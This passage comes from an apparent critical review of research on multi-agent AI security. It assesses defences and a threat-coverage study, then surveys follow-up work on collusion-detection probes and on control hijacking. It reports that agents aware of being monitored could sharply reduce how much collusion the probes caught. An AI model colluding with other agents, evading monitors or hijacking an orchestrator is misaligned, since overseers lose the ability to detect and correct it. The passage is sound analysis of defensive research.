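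The reply about structured protocols is stronger, because free-form language is hard to police. Even so, several of the most promising defences work by restoring structure, and they seem less new than the threats they address. CaMeL and Kaer both restrict permissions and control the flow of information, which are established ideas in computer security. SecMAS relies on an honest majority, as fault-tolerant systems often do.

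The distinction between known and anticipated threats is weaker because it is more about timing than subject matter. Once an anticipated attack happens, it belongs on a practical list too. The two communities also overlap. Three of the survey's authors list an affiliation with OWASP's agent security project.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. The best, from OWASP, covered 65.3%. But they used generative AI to draft the threats and told it to explain how each differed from risks already documented for single AI models, which made gaps in older frameworks more likely. They also report that no framework covers a majority of any threat category, which appears to contradict the 65.3% overall figure. The study offers some evidence that existing guidance is incomplete, but weaker evidence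 that a separate discipline is necessary.

### How other researchers have responded

Other researchers have taken up some of the group's terms and tools. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for evaluating multi-agent safety and security, cites *Open Challenges*, the security-tax paper and the collusion study. Rose and colleagues report that their benchmark was used by Das and colleagues to test agents that knew someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked most cases well, but the share of collusion they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. This use of the work is more substantial than a citation because it tests the work under harder conditions.

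Other teams have reached the same problems through different work. Mallick and colleagues took up control hijacking, in which a malicious agent redirects an orchestrator's plan, from the earlier work on ControlValve. Wang and colleagues started from weaknesses in how managers combine answers. Both teams' work advances parts of the agenda, but this does not show that the agenda prompted it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* criticises how researchers have evaluated detectors, which is a narrower issue than the dispute over the field.

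None of this is a response to Karbing's own research, since her name is on none of the group's papers in question.
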